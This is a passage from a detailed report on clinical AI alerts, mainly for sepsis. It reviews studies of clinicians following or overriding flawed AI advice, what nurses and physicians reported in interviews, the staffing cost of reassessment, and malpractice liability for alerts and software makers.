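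In the experiment closest to a hospital alert, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested three AI aids for recognising patients who were about to have an emergency (*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*). *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, from the nurse leaders' association AONL, reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used these aids to judge remotely monitored patients. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, and inaccurate ones made it much worse. Morey concludes in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that people and software together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly. Nearly all the participants were students, who may have deferred to the software more than experienced ward nurses would.

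### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Clinicians can fail by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice, and a hospital that tries to prevent one of these errors can easily cause more of the other. Suppose software gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and managers then warn clinicians to be more sceptical. Each cell in this invented example shows the number before the warning, then the number after it.

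| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80) | 76, then 64 | 4, then 16 |
| Advice is wrong (20) | 12, then 6 | 8, then 14 |

The warning reduces the number of wrong recommendations clinicians follow from 12 to 6. But they also reject 12 more correct ones, so total errors rise from 16 to 22. The warning is still worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

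In the same example, overrides rise from 12 to 30 even though clinicians make more mistakes overall. Thirty overrides could include all 20 wrong recommendations or none of them, yet a manager who looked only at that figure might think that clinicians had become better at catching errors. A policy stating that "the clinician may override" is even less informative, because it only describes what staff are allowed to do. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of research on decision support, arguing that common measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

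The result also depends on how often the software is right. Many sepsis alerts are correct only about 15% of the time. If the same were true of the 100 recommendations, and clinicians followed and rejected them in the same proportions as before, the warning would reduce errors from about 52 to about 29. Scepticism works much better when the software is usually wrong, although a hospital would still have to give heavy weight to the few extra cases of missed sepsis.

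In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues placed 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a chart, a vital signs monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and two of the six that each physician saw were unsafe.

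The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They let through about 13 unsafe recommendations and stopped about 44 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and a physician may have reasonably preferred another. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, which also counts physicians who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. Junior physicians asked for one much more often than senior physicians (70% against 28%). With those requests included, the two groups caught about the same share of unsafe doses.

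These physicians resisted bad advice far better than the radiologists did, but they had an easier task. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the result. The physicians had also assessed the patient and chosen their own doses before seeing the recommendation, whereas in most hospitals the alert comes first.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) covers subtler errors. The researchers first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Its recommendations were better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with one of three types of AI advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation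 chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen the best treatment in only 31.8%.

This result looks more encouraging than the one from Pakistan, in large part because the two studies made different comparisons. Qazi's team compared physicians given flawed advice with physicians given good advice, while Sivaraman's team compared physicians with the result of always following the AI. If each planted error in Pakistan made the leading diagnosis wrong, a physician who always followed ChatGPT could have been right in at most half of the cases, but the physicians reached 76.1%. Clinicians in both experiments therefore corrected some of the bad advice. The 31.8% also doesn't show how well the critical care physicians would have done without advice.

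### Do explanations protect clinicians?

Many alerts come with an explanation, such as the list of measurements that COMPOSER writes into the record in San Diego. An explanation could help a clinician notice that the software has relied on something irrelevant. This should have been easy in Jabbour's experiment. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet clinicians' accuracy was only 2.2 percentage points higher with explanations than without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

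Explanations may add little even when the advice is usually good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with an image marking the areas that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the marked image, but the second increase was not significant.

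Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, looked for a reason by using eye-tracking glasses to record the gaze of 19 of the physicians in the intensive care simulation. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe (962 looks on average, against 704 when it was safe), but almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked little more at the four explanations beside it, although the sample was too small to rule out a real increase. Festor and colleagues add that the physicians did not look at the chart or monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The physicians had studied both a few minutes earlier, so this may not have been carelessness.

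Written reasoning may work better than marked images or lists of inputs. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers randomly assigned 101 participants to diagnose radiology cases with no AI advice, a plain answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. They concluded that explaining the reasoning helped physicians find and correct errors. A doctor can check a statement such as "the patient has no fever" against the case notes. A coloured patch on a scan shows where the model found something, but the doctor has to guess how the model interpreted it. If this is why the written reasoning helped, an alert should state the facts it is based on in a form that staff can check at the bedside.

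Clinicians' opinions of AI explanations are a poor guide to how they use them. The physicians in the simulation rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians in Atlanta, and 79% said that understanding an AI system's output increased their trust in it. The same proportion agreed that relying on AI too much could harm patients. An explanation would increase that risk if it raised trust in incorrect output as well as correct output.

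### Judging first, showing uncertainty and training

Clinicians who commit to an answer before they see the AI's output have something to compare it with. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested this approach on trainee teachers, who were less easily misled when they had answered first. The researchers warn that people may cling to their first answer even when the advice is right, the same trade-off as in the two-by-two table.

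Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the model from the start. The other group answered first, showed the model their answers and then decided whether to revise them. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

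This trial is weak evidence against having physicians judge a case before they see the AI's advice, because the researchers planted no errors in that advice. The model alone scored at least 87%, so physicians did well by following it. A fair test needs advice that is wrong often enough for independent judgment to improve results. The trial does show that answering first did not stop physicians from learning from the model. After they saw its analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

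The average case took 688 seconds when physicians answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that was not significant. The gap grew to 92 seconds, and became significant, once the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For patients in septic shock, a 92-second delay would mean about 4 more deaths per 10,000 if the mortality increase that Rhee's team found for each hour without antibiotics is causal and builds up evenly. A forced pause before the advice appears would add at least the length of the pause, and the clinician might spend it waiting rather than thinking.

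Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but they noticed signs in the transcripts that the answer had influenced the analysis anyway. A hospital that wants two independent opinions would have to keep the clinician's opinion out of the model's input. That is difficult when the model reads the clinical notes, as the language model in San Diego's sepsis system does.

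Another remedy is to show clinicians how far they can trust the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light for the advice. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

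That is about half of the 14.0 points that physicians lost to planted errors in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The physicians saw all the cues together, so the trial can't show which ones helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models being right when ChatGPT is wrong. Nothing in the trial made them likely to repeat an error that a researcher had planted in ChatGPT's answer. In a real record, one misleading note could lead all four models to the same wrong advice, and a green light would then make that advice more convincing.

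Training alone does not reliably stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. All 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had completed 20 hours of teaching on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their output critically, yet the planted errors still misled many of them. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Experience may not correct the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from patients' outcomes when these contradicted an AI system's suggestions. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

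### What happens when there is no patient

In a vignette, the clinician can't examine the patient. The physicians in Everett's study pasted each case into the model, so they had the same facts as the software and could correct an error only by reasoning better. At the bedside, a clinician can find facts that the software never had, as Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. These experiments may therefore underestimate how many errors reassessment would catch.

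The mannequin in the intensive care simulation was only a partial substitute for a patient. Physicians could examine it, but given how much of their view it filled, they looked at it little more than chance would predict. They looked at the vital signs monitor more than 12 times as much as chance would predict. Nagendran and colleagues point out that physicians in a simulation cannot watch a patient change over time or consult the wider team.

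Other features of the experiments probably make clinicians look more independent than they are at work. The physicians in the simulation had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. In an editorial on Jabbour's study, Khera and colleagues wrote that the usual time pressures were likely to compound errors from automation bias, AuntMinnieEurope reports. Participants also had no manager telling them to follow a protocol.

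The advice in these experiments was also right more often than most sepsis alerts are. It was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, a third of the simulated patients, and half of the cases given to the misled group in Pakistan. When most alerts are false, the greater danger could be alert fatigue, which may lead staff to ignore a true alert. Experiments in which the software is usually right can't measure that risk well.

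A more direct test would measure how well clinicians search for evidence against an alert they have seen before examining the patient. Researchers could hide a decisive finding on an actor or a mannequin, such as a dialysis catheter under the gown, and randomly assign clinicians to arrive with a sepsis alert or with only the ordinary handover. The researchers would record whether each clinician found the catheter, how long it took and whether the clinician changed the fluid order. Some of the patients should need the fluid, so that the researchers could also count clinicians who wrongly withheld it.

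The physicians in Pakistan had the whole case in front of them, but readers of AI summaries may not, so summaries need a different experiment. Researchers could omit one important fact, such as tests for a kidney transplant, from some summaries and leave the full record a click away. To measure how well readers guard against omissions, they could calculate the share who opened the record and found the fact. They could also record how long readers of complete summaries spent searching, to see how much time that caution takes.

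### Loss of skill

These experiments are all short, so they can't show how years of working with AI affect a clinician's own ability. This matters for the rule because the quality of a reassessment depends on the ability of the clinician doing it. In a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after they had become used to having it than before. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI could also explain the drop.

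The colonoscopy result may not carry over to alerts. The colonoscopy software helps doctors spot growths on a screen, which is the same task they are practising. A sepsis alert leaves the bedside examination to the clinician, who keeps practising it as long as alerts lead to visits to the patient. The skill more obviously at risk is noticing a deteriorating patient without a prompt. To check for this, a hospital could hide alerts on randomly chosen wards for short periods and measure how soon staff recognised sepsis on their own, while a separate team watched the scores for safety.

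## Interviews, ward observation and individual cases

In the experiments, each clinician had one patient at a time and didn't have to persuade colleagues. On a ward, the person who receives an alert often can't order treatment, and the person who can may be in an operating theatre. Interviews and observation help explain how staff divide the work. They don't reliably show how common a problem is, because the samples are small and people who volunteer to talk about AI may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

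### What clinicians want from an alert

Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians in Atlanta about their trust in AI recommendations. 

Of these clinicians, 75% said they would trust the recommendations for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating ward patient, 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care, and 44% for an emergency patient without a diagnosis.

Clinicians trust AI less when patients are very ill, even though, by the threshold model, septic shock gives them the best reason to act on an alert at once. This complicates the case for letting alerts start treatment automatically in septic shock. From the interviews, Darla's team concludes that clinicians think harder decisions need more human judgment. Clinicians may also find it easy to trust advice about a stable patient because little depends on it.

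The team interviewed 11 people: six nurses, three physicians and two advanced practice providers (the American term for nurse practitioners and physician assistants). The interviewees compared two versions of a mock alert about which intravenous fluid to give an infected patient. One version had buttons to accept or reject a change of fluid. In the other, the software had already changed the order, and a clinician who disagreed would have to cancel the change. Ten of the 11 preferred the first version.

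The preference against automatic orders was clear, but the sample was small. The two versions also differed in wording, everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and several of the researchers work on the trial that supplied the alerts. Darla and colleagues warn that the design clinicians prefer may not work best, because busy staff can easily miss or postpone an optional alert. Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. Omitting it would make automation bias harder to resist, because clinicians can't allow for a model's weaknesses if they don't know that a model produced the advice.

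Five of those interviewed, all physicians or advanced practice providers, also discussed a 54-year-old man in septic shock. They saw little use for AI in choosing the first fluids and antibiotics when the case was uncomplicated. They were more open to it for later decisions, such as how much more fluid to give and whether to add steroids. In the survey, however, 41 people wanted AI to help select antibiotics, more than chose any other use. The survey question did not specify an uncomplicated case, which may explain the difference. The researchers left nurses out of the case discussion because the decisions might fall outside their scope of practice, although nurses are the first to receive many sepsis alerts.

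For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) spent 25 hours over three days in November 2023 interviewing and observing staff in one intensive care unit for heart and chest surgery at a large academic hospital. They interviewed seven nurses, three advanced practice providers, two surgeons and two critical care physicians about a planned system that would predict complications such as kidney injury and stroke, but did not show anyone a prototype.

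Participants wanted the system to give them new information, but they disagreed about how certain a prediction should be to trigger an alert. A nurse practitioner or physician assistant thought anything above 75% would be strong. A new nurse suggested 85% to 90% and doubted that a 50% or 60% chance was worth knowing. One critical care physician said he or she would ignore anything short of near certainty.

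San Diego's combined sepsis system, at 58.2%, would fail even the most lenient of these tests, and Epic's model in Massachusetts never exceeded 50% at any threshold. A 75% chance of infection is also far above the invented 20% threshold for treatment. These clinicians seem to want an alert that confirms an infection, whereas under the usual rule an alert is only a reason to assess the patient. Their workload makes the demand understandable, but an alert that strict would miss many patients whom a bedside visit could help.

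Staff said they rarely used the sepsis prediction tool already in the unit's record system. They thought their own judgment was at least as good, and they distrusted the tool because heart failure, which is common among their patients, can look very much like sepsis. One participant had worked at hospitals where the sepsis alert came about four hours after the patient's condition changed, by which time the patient might have recovered or become much worse.

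### Who checks and who decides

Nurses on the heart surgery unit often check an alarm before a physician hears about it. A patient brushing their teeth can set off the alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm, so the nurse looks at the patient first. If a ventilator alarm sounds because a tube has come loose, the nurse reconnects the tube and takes no further action. Staff refer to alarms by the colours on the monitor. For a red alarm, they page a physician or advanced practice provider or speak to them directly. For a yellow alarm, they call or send a chat message, depending on the urgency. They often tell nobody about a blue alarm.

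One surgeon told Barry and colleagues that physicians should not hear about an alert until someone has validated it. This protects physicians from interruptions, but only because nurses deal with the false alarms. One nurse estimated that 85% of the unit's alarms were false and said that nurses were ethically obliged to check every one. A critical care physician said that at least 99% of the alerts in the record system were unhelpful and that most providers ignored them. The nurse was talking about bedside alarms and the physician about pop-ups, and neither kind is mostly generated by AI. Still, nurses would have much less freedom than physicians to ignore a new AI alert.

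Nurses' checks also affect the quality of the data. On a busy shift they can fall behind in charting, and some devices require them to enter readings by hand every hour. The software may then issue an alert based on old readings. A nurse who knows the patient's current condition can spot this, but a physician reading the alert elsewhere can't. Barry's team therefore suggests adding a warning to a prediction when its data are missing or out of date.

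Duke University Hospital built a similar division of labour into Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system introduced in its emergency department in 2018. Rapid response nurses monitored patients' risk scores on a tablet and telephoned the emergency physicians, who decided on treatment. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a study by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes how much unofficial work the nurses did to make the system usable, such as reading the chart before a call and finding a way to raise the alert without seeming to question the physician's competence. The nurses gained a reason to telephone a physician about a patient they were not treating, but they had no power to make the physician act.

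A remote monitoring team gains a different kind of authority. The nurses at UCHealth's remote centre in Colorado can decide that an alert needs no response, which saves their bedside colleagues a visit. But if policy requires bedside staff to evaluate everything the centre sends, the remote nurses also control part of the bedside staff's working day. A charge nurse gains authority when an alert comes with a protocol, because the instruction to start fluids no longer has to rest on the charge nurse's own assessment of the patient. A bedside nurse who objects, as Hart did, then has to argue against both a senior colleague and the hospital's policy. Physicians lose the least authority, since in most of these arrangements only they can order treatment.

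Nurses often have little say in how these systems are designed. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says that some companies developing language models employ physicians but no nurses. He recommends that any redesign of emergency triage involve both a nurse informatics specialist, who knows how an alert moves through the record system, and a triage nurse, who knows what it is like to receive one halfway through an assessment.

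Goettl is nevertheless hopeful about sepsis alerts. He describes a patient whose heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125. A conventional alarm sounds only at the last reading. Software could detect the trend earlier and connect it with a borderline fever, a nurse's note about vomiting and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. He gives no hospital results for such software, but his example explains why a nurse might welcome an alert that lists the findings behind it.

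### BioButton at UC Davis and central monitoring at Kaiser

In 2023, UC Davis Health began a pilot of the BioButton, a chest sensor, with patients on its bone marrow transplant unit. Nurse Melissa Beebe, who criticised the sensor for measuring the wrong things to detect a brain bleed, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague. She said they reported a change in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing.

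Beebe, who is also a union representative, had used a clause in the union contract to request a formal discussion with management before the launch. The nurses wanted to know how the sensor would perform on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert. According to Beebe, managers had few clear answers. Without an expected response time, a nurse with several patients has to guess whether a vague alert should interrupt a medication round.

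The hospital stopped using the sensors after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients much sooner than the device did. UC Davis Health said it had piloted the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. Neither account gives figures. Because the hospital kept its existing monitors running, it could learn whether the sensor added anything without depending on it.

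Elven Mitchell, who has been an intensive care nurse for 13 years and serves on the rapid response team at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, estimates that about half of the central team's alerts are false. This is one person's impression, but if he is right, these alerts are more accurate than most of the sepsis alerts that researchers have measured, perhaps because the central team screens out some false ones. Bedside staff must still evaluate every alert, and Mitchell says his colleagues have trouble trusting them.

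Kaiser replied that its AI monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously. This doesn't contradict Mitchell's complaint, because nurses and physicians at Kaiser may be free to decide on treatment but have no choice about whether to spend time on an alert. A nurse who believes another patient needs attention more urgently can't act on that judgment if the policy treats every alert as equally deserving of a visit.

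### A warning on the wrong side of the chest

Clinicians may correctly doubt an alert and still have to spend time and money disproving it. RT Medical, drawing on the trade publication Health Imaging, summarises a case report in *Emergency Radiology* by the cardiologist Fulvio Cacciapuoti and colleagues. An 81-year-old man had a routine chest X-ray after doctors implanted a pacemaker on his left side. Software that analysed the X-ray marked a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) at the top of his right lung. He had no pneumothorax, and the care team disagreed with the software, but they ordered more imaging and reassessed him as a precaution.

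The team had good reason for its doubt. Pneumothorax follows about 1% to 2% of pacemaker implants. It happens when the needle that enters the vein below the collarbone also punctures the lining of the lung, so it occurs on the side of the procedure. The software analysed only the image, without information about the operation.

*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* provides data for estimating how much the side matters. The researchers used CT scans to check the software's readings of X-rays taken with patients lying on their backs. The software detected 61.0% of pneumothoraces and wrongly marked 19 of 340 clear sides, or 5.6%. A mark was therefore about 11 times as common on a side with a pneumothorax as on a side without one.

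If the software in the pacemaker case were equally accurate, a mark on the left, where the risk after the procedure is about 1.5%, would raise the probability to about 14%. If the risk on the right were 0.1%, an invented figure for an elderly patient with no puncture on that side, the same mark would raise it only to about 1%.

The team could reasonably disagree with the software and still order the extra imaging. A second X-ray takes a few minutes, and a missed pneumothorax can become dangerous, so even a 1% chance may justify looking again. But a hundred patients without a pneumothorax have 200 clear sides, which would produce about 11 false marks at the 5.6% rate. If staff check some of these with a CT scan, they expose patients to more radiation and occupy a scanner that others need. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026)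 used an online simulation to test how AI readings affect emergency physicians' requests for chest CT. They concluded that the software redirected CT use rather than reducing it.

A single case can't show how often such errors happen, and journals are more likely to publish a striking failure than a routine success. This case does illustrate a simple remedy. RT Medical recommends that every request for an X-ray after a procedure state the procedure and the side, which gives the person reading the film the decisive fact even if the software lacks it.

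### Reassessment as a limited resource

The rule that a clinician should look again after every alert works only if somebody has time to do it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of alerts under limited staffing, with a sepsis warning system as the main example. Its simulation is based on data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. One physician assistant covers about 200 patients and has to divide their time between new alerts and patients already under treatment.

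Suppose the physician assistant works a 12-hour shift and is following 20 patients with sepsis who each need three 10-minute checks. The checks take 600 of the 720 minutes, which leaves time for six new assessments of 20 minutes each. If ten alerts arrive, answering the other four means skipping eight checks on patients who are known to have sepsis. At a positive predictive value of 14.5%, those four alerts would on average include fewer than one true case. The skipped checks could have revealed that an antibiotic was failing or that a patient had received too much fluid.

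Chan's team also gives a simplified example with 100 people. Adapted to a hospital, it assumes that staff request a reassessment for 60% of flagged patients and 10% of the others. The patients' chances of needing a reassessment are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the software ranks the patients perfectly. If the hospital team receives more requests than it can handle, it chooses among them at random. The number of patients in need whom it reaches depends on both the threshold for flagging patients and the staffing.

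| Patients flagged | Requests for reassessment | Patients in need reached, with time for 10 visits | Patients in need reached, with time for 40 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 7.1 | 17.8 |
| 40 | 30 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 6.5 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 60 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

With time for only 10 visits, flagging about 30 patients works best, because further alerts add people who need a visit less and compete for the same places. With time for 40 visits, flagging 60 patients works best, and flagging 30 would leave 15 places unused. The right alert threshold therefore depends on the number of visits possible as well as on accuracy.

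On a real ward, far fewer than half of the patients need an urgent reassessment, and a sensible clinician would not choose among them at random. Chan and colleagues found that their main result largely holds when staff prioritize patients with high scores. In the sepsis simulation, commonly used thresholds gave up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 could also reach up to 22.8% more true cases than one with an AUROC of 0.826 when each used its own best threshold.

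A hospital that followed this reasoning might raise the threshold at night, when fewer staff are on duty. Two patients with the same score could then receive different responses because one became ill at 3 p.m. and the other at 3 a.m. Some clinicians would find that hard to defend. But a fixed threshold doesn't remove the difference, because the night patient's alert goes unanswered until someone is free, and the hospital may have no record of the delay.

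Economic studies can easily leave this cost out. In their Korean model, Lee and colleagues assumed that a clinician reassesses the patient at the bedside after every alert, but they assigned no separate cost to the visit, the chart review or any tests after a false one. Using the developer's estimated price of 1.2 million won (about $890) per intensive care admission, they found the system good value at 8.37 million won per year of healthy life gained. They assumed that correctly flagging a patient lowers the risk of death by 15%. That figure came from research on specialist staffing and remote monitoring in intensive care, where much of any benefit presumably came from clinicians' time. The model therefore attributes the benefit of extra attention to the alert but leaves out part of the cost of that attention.

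### How hospitals organise the response

Hospitals have found several ways to make sure an alert leads to timely reassessment. The examples here come from the systems described in earlier sections.

| Part of the procedure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Named recipient | The patient's nurse in San Diego; nurse and physician together at Stanford; the rapid response team in New Jersey |
| Response time | First nursing assessment within 5 minutes in Wenzhou; arrival of the emergency team within 10 minutes in Seoul |
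| No answer | In the wearable sensor pilot, a reminder to the ward nurse after 15 minutes and an alert to the senior nurse after 30 |
| Recorded decision | One of three set answers in San Diego; a physician's form in Qatar stating whether sepsis is ruled out |
| Follow-up by managers | Reports every two weeks on staff responses in the SCREEN trial |

Naming one recipient for each alert keeps staff from assuming that someone else has answered, but the name has to change with the shift. One participant in Barry's study had switched off message notifications because colleagues sent messages at three in the morning to people who were off duty. An alert sent to a particular person rather than to whoever holds the role can therefore go unanswered for hours. A five-minute response limit may suit a patient with falling blood pressure, but applying it to every slightly raised score would interrupt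 more urgent work.

Clinicians who override an alert should record what they found. An entry such as "dialysis catheter, breathless, fluid withheld" gives a reviewer the evidence and helps the next clinician on the case, whereas "no infection suspected" gives only the nurse's conclusion. But staff on the heart surgery unit complained of both documentation and constant clicking, so a form that takes two minutes might not be worth the time. A short menu of common findings with an optional line of text would probably be enough.

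The procedures described here give less guidance on disagreements between nurses and physicians. In Seoul, ward staff can telephone the medical emergency team themselves even when the score is too low to trigger a call, which partly addresses this problem. A nurse who thinks a physician has dismissed an alert too quickly can ask for another assessment. Hart instead needed a way to stop treatment that he thought the alert had wrongly started. A hospital could allow any clinician who has examined the patient to pause a protocol order, for no more than a few minutes if the patient is in shock, and call a named senior physician. The policy would require that physician to come, rather than leaving it to chance.

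Staff also need to learn the procedure before the alert goes live. Several clinicians Darla's team interviewed had seen new systems arrive with little explanation and no chance to ask questions. They preferred learning from trained colleagues on the ward, whom the hospital calls super users, to taking an online course.

Reviewing errors is harder than reviewing responses, because the alert system's records contain only the patients it flagged. To find the others, a hospital has to list every patient who developed sepsis, moved unexpectedly to intensive care or died, then check whether an alert had gone out and what staff did about it. Lee's team assumes that good practice includes periodic review of both false alerts and missed high-risk patients. RT Medical recommends that radiologists also have a simple way to report each disagreement with the software. By combining the outcome review with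 these reports, a hospital could distinguish patients the software missed from those whose correct alert a clinician overrode. It would then know whether to change the software or its threshold, or to talk with the staff involved.

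## Who is held liable when an alert is followed or ignored

A hospital reviews a missed or mistaken alert to decide what to change. If the patient was harmed, a court may review the same events to decide whether anyone should pay compensation. Most claims for compensation are for negligence. In the United States, Germany, and England and Wales, the patient generally has to prove that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and injured them as a result.

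The staff treating a patient clearly owe a duty, so most arguments are about the other elements of a malpractice claim. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello's slides for clinicians, describes a change in how American law defines the standard of care. The older standard was what a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would customarily do. The newer one, from a 2024 restatement of malpractice law, is what similar providers regard as competent, and common practice can fall short of that. The critical care physician in Barry's study said that most providers ignore the record system's alerts. Under the newer standard, that custom would not excuse a colleague who missed sepsis.

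A bad outcome doesn't prove a breach. A competent clinician can examine a patient carefully, decide against antibiotics and turn out to be wrong.

### Four combinations of alert and response

The table lists failures that a patient's lawyer could allege in each situation. Whether a claim would succeed depends on the facts and the jurisdiction.

| | Clinician | Hospital | Software maker |
|---|---|---|---|
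| Correct alert, followed | Treated the right illness in an unsafe way | Protocol allowed no exceptions | Little to allege |
| Correct alert, ignored | Did not look at the patient | Sent the alert to someone off duty, or had nobody free to respond | Design hid or delayed the alert |
| Wrong alert, followed | Skipped an examination that would have exposed the error | Told staff to treat on the alert alone | Software performed worse than the maker claimed |
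| Wrong alert, overridden | Missed a different illness | Gave staff no time for a proper examination | Little to allege |

A correct alert can still lead to a claim if staff follow it badly. Hart's patient in Nevada may have had sepsis, in which case the alert was right, but a large volume of fluid could still have injured her. A clinician who saw the dialysis catheter and gave the fluid anyway would need a good reason.

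When staff ignore a correct alert, it may be easy to show a breach but hard to prove that it caused the harm. In Rhee's study, mortality among patients in shock rose by 1.5 percentage points for each hour before antibiotics. If 20% of such patients died with immediate treatment (an invented figure), 24.5% would die after a three-hour delay, and the delay would account for about 18% of those deaths. Courts in England and Wales and in many American states ask whether the delay more likely than not caused the death, and 18% is well short of that. Some American states also compensate patients for a lost chance of survival. Experts can argue from the individual patient's condition rather than the average, and a claim usually gets stronger the longer the delay.

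Causation is often easier to prove when staff followed a wrong alert. If a patient becomes breathless after two litres of fluid, for example, the fluid is an obvious possible cause. The dispute is then about whether the treatment was reasonable at the time. If a physician examined a feverish patient with low blood pressure and gave antibiotics for what proved to be a virus, there was probably no breach. The hospital would find the same treatment much harder to defend if nobody had examined the patient.

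Overriding a wrong alert seldom injures anyone, so it seldom reaches a court. Most sepsis alerts are false, and clinicians who override those are right that the patient does not have sepsis. Judges and juries mostly see cases in which the alert was correct, which distorts their view of how often overriding an alert is a mistake.

Mello's slides also cover a situation in which no alert appears. In her invented case, a hospital's software scans 60 factors every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. Mr. Park, who has just had surgery, has unusual baseline vital signs. The software issues no alert, and by the time the nurse notices his decline, he is severely septic. He dies despite appropriate treatment. Mello asks whether the nurse should have watched him more closely, and whether the hospital had told nurses how well the software worked and instructed them to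 use it only to supplement their existing screening. If the hospital replaced that screening with the software, it partly caused the nurse's failure to notice his decline sooner.

### Suing the company that made the software

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes several obstacles for American patients who sue a software maker. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can see how the model works. Federal preemption blocks some state claims over devices the FDA has reviewed. Preemption should be less of an obstacle to claims over Bayesian Health's sepsis flag, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance by the 510(k) route generally does not block such claims.

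Claims are more likely to succeed when the patient can point to a specific defect. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a Virginia case, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. An alert that disappeared before anyone answered it might be a comparable defect. The patient has to show how and why the software failed, so a missed case of sepsis would not be enough on its own.

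The court case most similar to one about a clinical alert is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, from Alabama in 2023. Heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right decision independently. But it dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave physicians the final decision and partly because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

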